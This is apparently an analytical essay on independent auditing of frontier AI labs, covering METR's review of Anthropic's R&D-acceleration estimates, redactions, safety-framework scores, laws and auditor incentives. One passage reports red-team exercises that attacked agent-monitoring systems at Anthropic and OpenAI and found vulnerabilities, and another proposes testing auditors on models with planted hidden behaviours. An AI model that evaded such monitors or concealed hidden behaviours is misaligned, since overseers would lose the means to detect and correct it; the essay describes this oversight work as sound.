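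Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 times or 3 times. Part of the evidence was the capability index that Kaplan used in the argument over perplexity. METR found that its scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

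That interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the errors in each model's score. Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later rise look steeper.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8 and everything else 0.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since people can set up experiments much faster and still have to wait for the results.

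METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

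In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration in R&D, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

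Anthropic's public statement was technically compatible with the indicator, since 1.97 is less than two. An outsider could not have shown that the statement gave the wrong impression without access to the private version.

### What a reader can and can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It included intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to redact information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

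| METR's finding | What a reader can examine | What a reader has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast | Released models' scores on public benchmarks | Scores of unreleased models, and the company's internal benchmarks |
| AI causes most of the acceleration | METR's published reasoning | Most of the internal measurements and what staff said in interviews |
| The August report understated the acceleration | The wording of the public report | The private report |
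| METR reached its conclusions independently | Its disclosures about payment, redactions and conflicts of interest | That the disclosures are complete |

Someone who carefully checked the public evidence might well reach the wrong conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, a person looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and had otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of the unreleased models make that hard to believe. A thousand people analysing the public scores would all lack that evidence, so here a few people with access learned more than any number could without it.

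The same case shows the weakness of relying on a few people. If METR misread the redacted evidence, nobody outside the two organisations can find the mistake. METR's own staff did not all agree, and readers can't examine the evidence they disagreed about.

Readers can at least judge METR by its conduct. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and framing of a survey. An auditor that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published this. METR also disclosed that one member of the later team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

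Other details are less reassuring. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether they mattered to its findings, so a company can't secretly cut the criticism from a report, but it can still choose a more accommodating auditor next time.

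An audit that readers can't check can still be useful if the company fixes what the auditors find. METR's *Updates* page lists two three-week exercises from 2026 in which testers attacked the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. In both, they found new vulnerabilities that customers could not have found, because the monitors run only inside the companies. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems. Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this, so the public has to take OpenAI's word for it.

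### Promises that are too vague to check

Companies' safety policies give both auditors and outsiders little to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

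A third party can replicate a finding that a model is below a danger threshold only if the developer says what the threshold is. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Companies often qualified commitments to major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", which make it hard for a compliance review to establish that a commitment was broken.

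The policies also included little on independent scrutiny inside the companies. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. If a company has no internal auditor, an outside auditor will have fewer records to work from and nobody there whose job is to look for the same problems.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written rather than what they did, and many of the scores involve judgement. But they published a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion. Although the scoring took expertise, anyone who thinks a score is unfair can find the passage and dispute it with little more than reading.

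### What laws and agreements require

Governments have asked for outside checks in quite different ways.

| Rule or proposal | Outside check | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | None required; developers describe how they use third parties | The safety policy and a report on each new model, with redactions |
| EU code of practice | Independent evaluators before release, with exceptions; free access for some researchers afterwards | Summaries in some cases; regulators see more |
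| California's SB 813 (proposed in 2025) | Voluntary certification by private organisations that the state licenses | Which developers have a certificate |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Each signatory hires an external auditor | No date for the audits to finish |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety policy and follow it, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The law therefore gives companies some reason to keep their promises vague, since precise promises are easier to break.

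The EU code comes closest to providing for both deep and broad checking. Developers who sign it agree to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a great deal while so few evaluators exist. Developers also agree to give suitable outside researchers free access after release, including to versions with fewer safeguards, and not to sue them for good-faith testing.

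The nonprofit Fathom has promoted a proposal for licensed verification organisations, and SB 813 was an early version of it. The state would license private bodies, which would set standards and certify developers who met them. A certified developer would get some legal protection if someone sued over harm from its model. Supporters think that private organisations can update technical standards faster than a legislature and that the legal protection gives developers a reason to take part. One objection is that developers would look for the most lenient organisation, and that an injured person would then find it harder to win compensation. The state could revoke licences, but it would need enough expertise of its own to know when. The bill stalled in committee in 2025.

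The White House accord is voluntary. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. It had no deadlines until December 2026, when the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to those listed by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then.

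A company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on 31 December. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies hire them. Companies have kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. Researchers scored 16 companies on their 2023 promises to the White House, using public evidence up to the end of 2024, and gave OpenAI 83% and Apple 13%.

Government evaluators would not depend on a developer's fees, but they can face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the US government's centre for evaluating advanced AI, officially an independent part of the Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House also had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models before release, and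 that only a select group of companies would know the details. Outsiders can't tell whether an official approval means much if they can't read the criteria.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason not to upset them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other services, and it approved accounts that concealed enormous debts. Andersen had annual revenue of more than $9 billion to protect, yet it failed to stop Enron's fraud and then collapsed. This counts against the common argument that an auditor's need to protect its reputation keeps it honest.

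Better evidence comes from an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Each plant normally hired its own pollution auditor. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. For half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and their plants polluted less.

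The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Simple arithmetic suggests why the combination works. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $5 million from a developer in future, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing that income by 40 percentage points. Honesty costs the auditor $2 million on average. If a second team rechecks one report in five and detects half of the false reports it rechecks, an auditor who lies has a 10% chance of getting caught, so the penalty has to exceed $20 million to make lying unprofitable. If someone other than the developer assigns the auditors, a critical report costs them nothing and they have much less reason to lie.

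Pollution readings are easier to repeat than a judgement about how much AI speeds up research, so the results may not fully apply to AI. The recheck in particular needs a measurement that two competent people would agree on, which is one reason for auditors to prefer repeatable tests where possible.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for easy treatment, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They think research into other ways of paying auditors is urgent. They also propose a body to oversee auditors that could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that the United States created after Enron to inspect accounting firms.

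Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial condition, since it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026 and took no fee for the Anthropic assessment. But it still depends on companies for access, and it discloses that several have given it tokens for its research.

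The consulting firm Accenture is a harder case. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it could lose work if a finding made its customers wary of AI. But its experience with those customers may help it notice problems that a research group would miss. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

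Insurance is another way to pay for inspections. An insurer that must pay for accidents wants to know the real risk, and can charge more or refuse cover if an inspection goes badly. Since the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company has inspected the boilers it insures. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments quickly settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, and require developers who sell to the state to carry explicit cover for those risks.

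This works much less well for catastrophes, because insurers limit what they will pay. Suppose a policy pays at most $500 million, a disaster would cost society $50 billion, and a thorough audit would cut the yearly chance of one by 0.1 percentage points. The audit saves the insurer $500,000 a year on average and everyone else nearly $50 million. The insurer would not spend $2 million on it, though society should. Insurers also have few past AI accidents to base prices on. Insurance therefore looks most useful for frequent, moderate losses, such as those from faulty code or leaked data. Governments would probably have to pay for or require checks on anything worse.

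### Using auditors and outsiders together

Auditors and outsiders can each find flaws that the other group misses. Suppose half of a system's flaws are visible in the released product and the other half can only be found inside the company. An auditor finds 60% of each. Fifty outsiders each have a 5% chance of finding any given flaw in the product and can't find the rest. If their misses are unrelated, the outsiders together find 92% of the visible flaws, or 46% of the total. The auditor and the outsiders together find about 78%.

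A second auditor, equally good and fully independent of the first, would do better than the fifty outsiders and raise the total to 84%. But at the prices used above, a second audit would cost about $110,000, compared with $1,200 for fifty refusal tests. Two auditors reading the same records from the same company would also probably miss some of the same things.

The simplest way to combine the two approaches is for auditors to publish whatever others can safely rerun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, stressed repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise as well as access. An auditor that has measured how often a model refuses requests could publish the scoring program and some of the requests, and confirm that the model it examined was the one on sale. Outsiders could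 then keep testing the product after the audit and report any change in the refusal rate. This would help with Brundage and colleagues' worry that an audit can be out of date within days.

Confidentiality may only be a temporary obstacle, since information about training methods is worth less to competitors once they have made the same discoveries. METR and Anthropic could publish a commitment to the complete report immediately and the report itself two years later. The auditors would then know that other experts would eventually check their reasoning. Some details, such as weapons information, would have to stay secret for longer, as in the restricted tiers proposed for NeurIPS papers. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress demand the unredacted METR report, which would be quicker.

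When several auditors look for flaws in the same system, the public can estimate the total number of flaws from how much the auditors' lists overlap, without seeing the flaws themselves. Suppose one auditor finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first auditor found 10 of the second's 15, or two thirds, so its 20 are probably about two thirds of the total. The total would then be about 30, of which the two auditors have found 25. In general, the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each auditor found and *m* is the overlap. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

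The estimate assumes that the auditors worked separately and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If both auditors mostly find the easy ones, their findings overlap more and the estimate is too low. It also leaves out flaws in anything the company kept from both auditors. Still, if the overlap were 2 instead of 10, the estimate would be 150 flaws, and readers would know that the auditors had probably found only a small fraction of them.

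Companies already use more than one evaluator. By October 2026, Anthropic was working with METR, Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. But if each examines a different subject, none of them is rechecking another's conclusions. Asking two of them to examine the same important claim separately, and to publish their answers before seeing each other's, would let others compare the results.

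Outsiders could also help to test the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme, which could test applicants on models with planted secrets, like those in AuditBench. Examiners would give each applicant some new models, keep the planted behaviours secret until the end, and then publish the models along with every applicant's answers. People with no access to any AI company could check the marking. They would know how often each auditor had found the planted secrets, though not whether a particular confidential audit was right.
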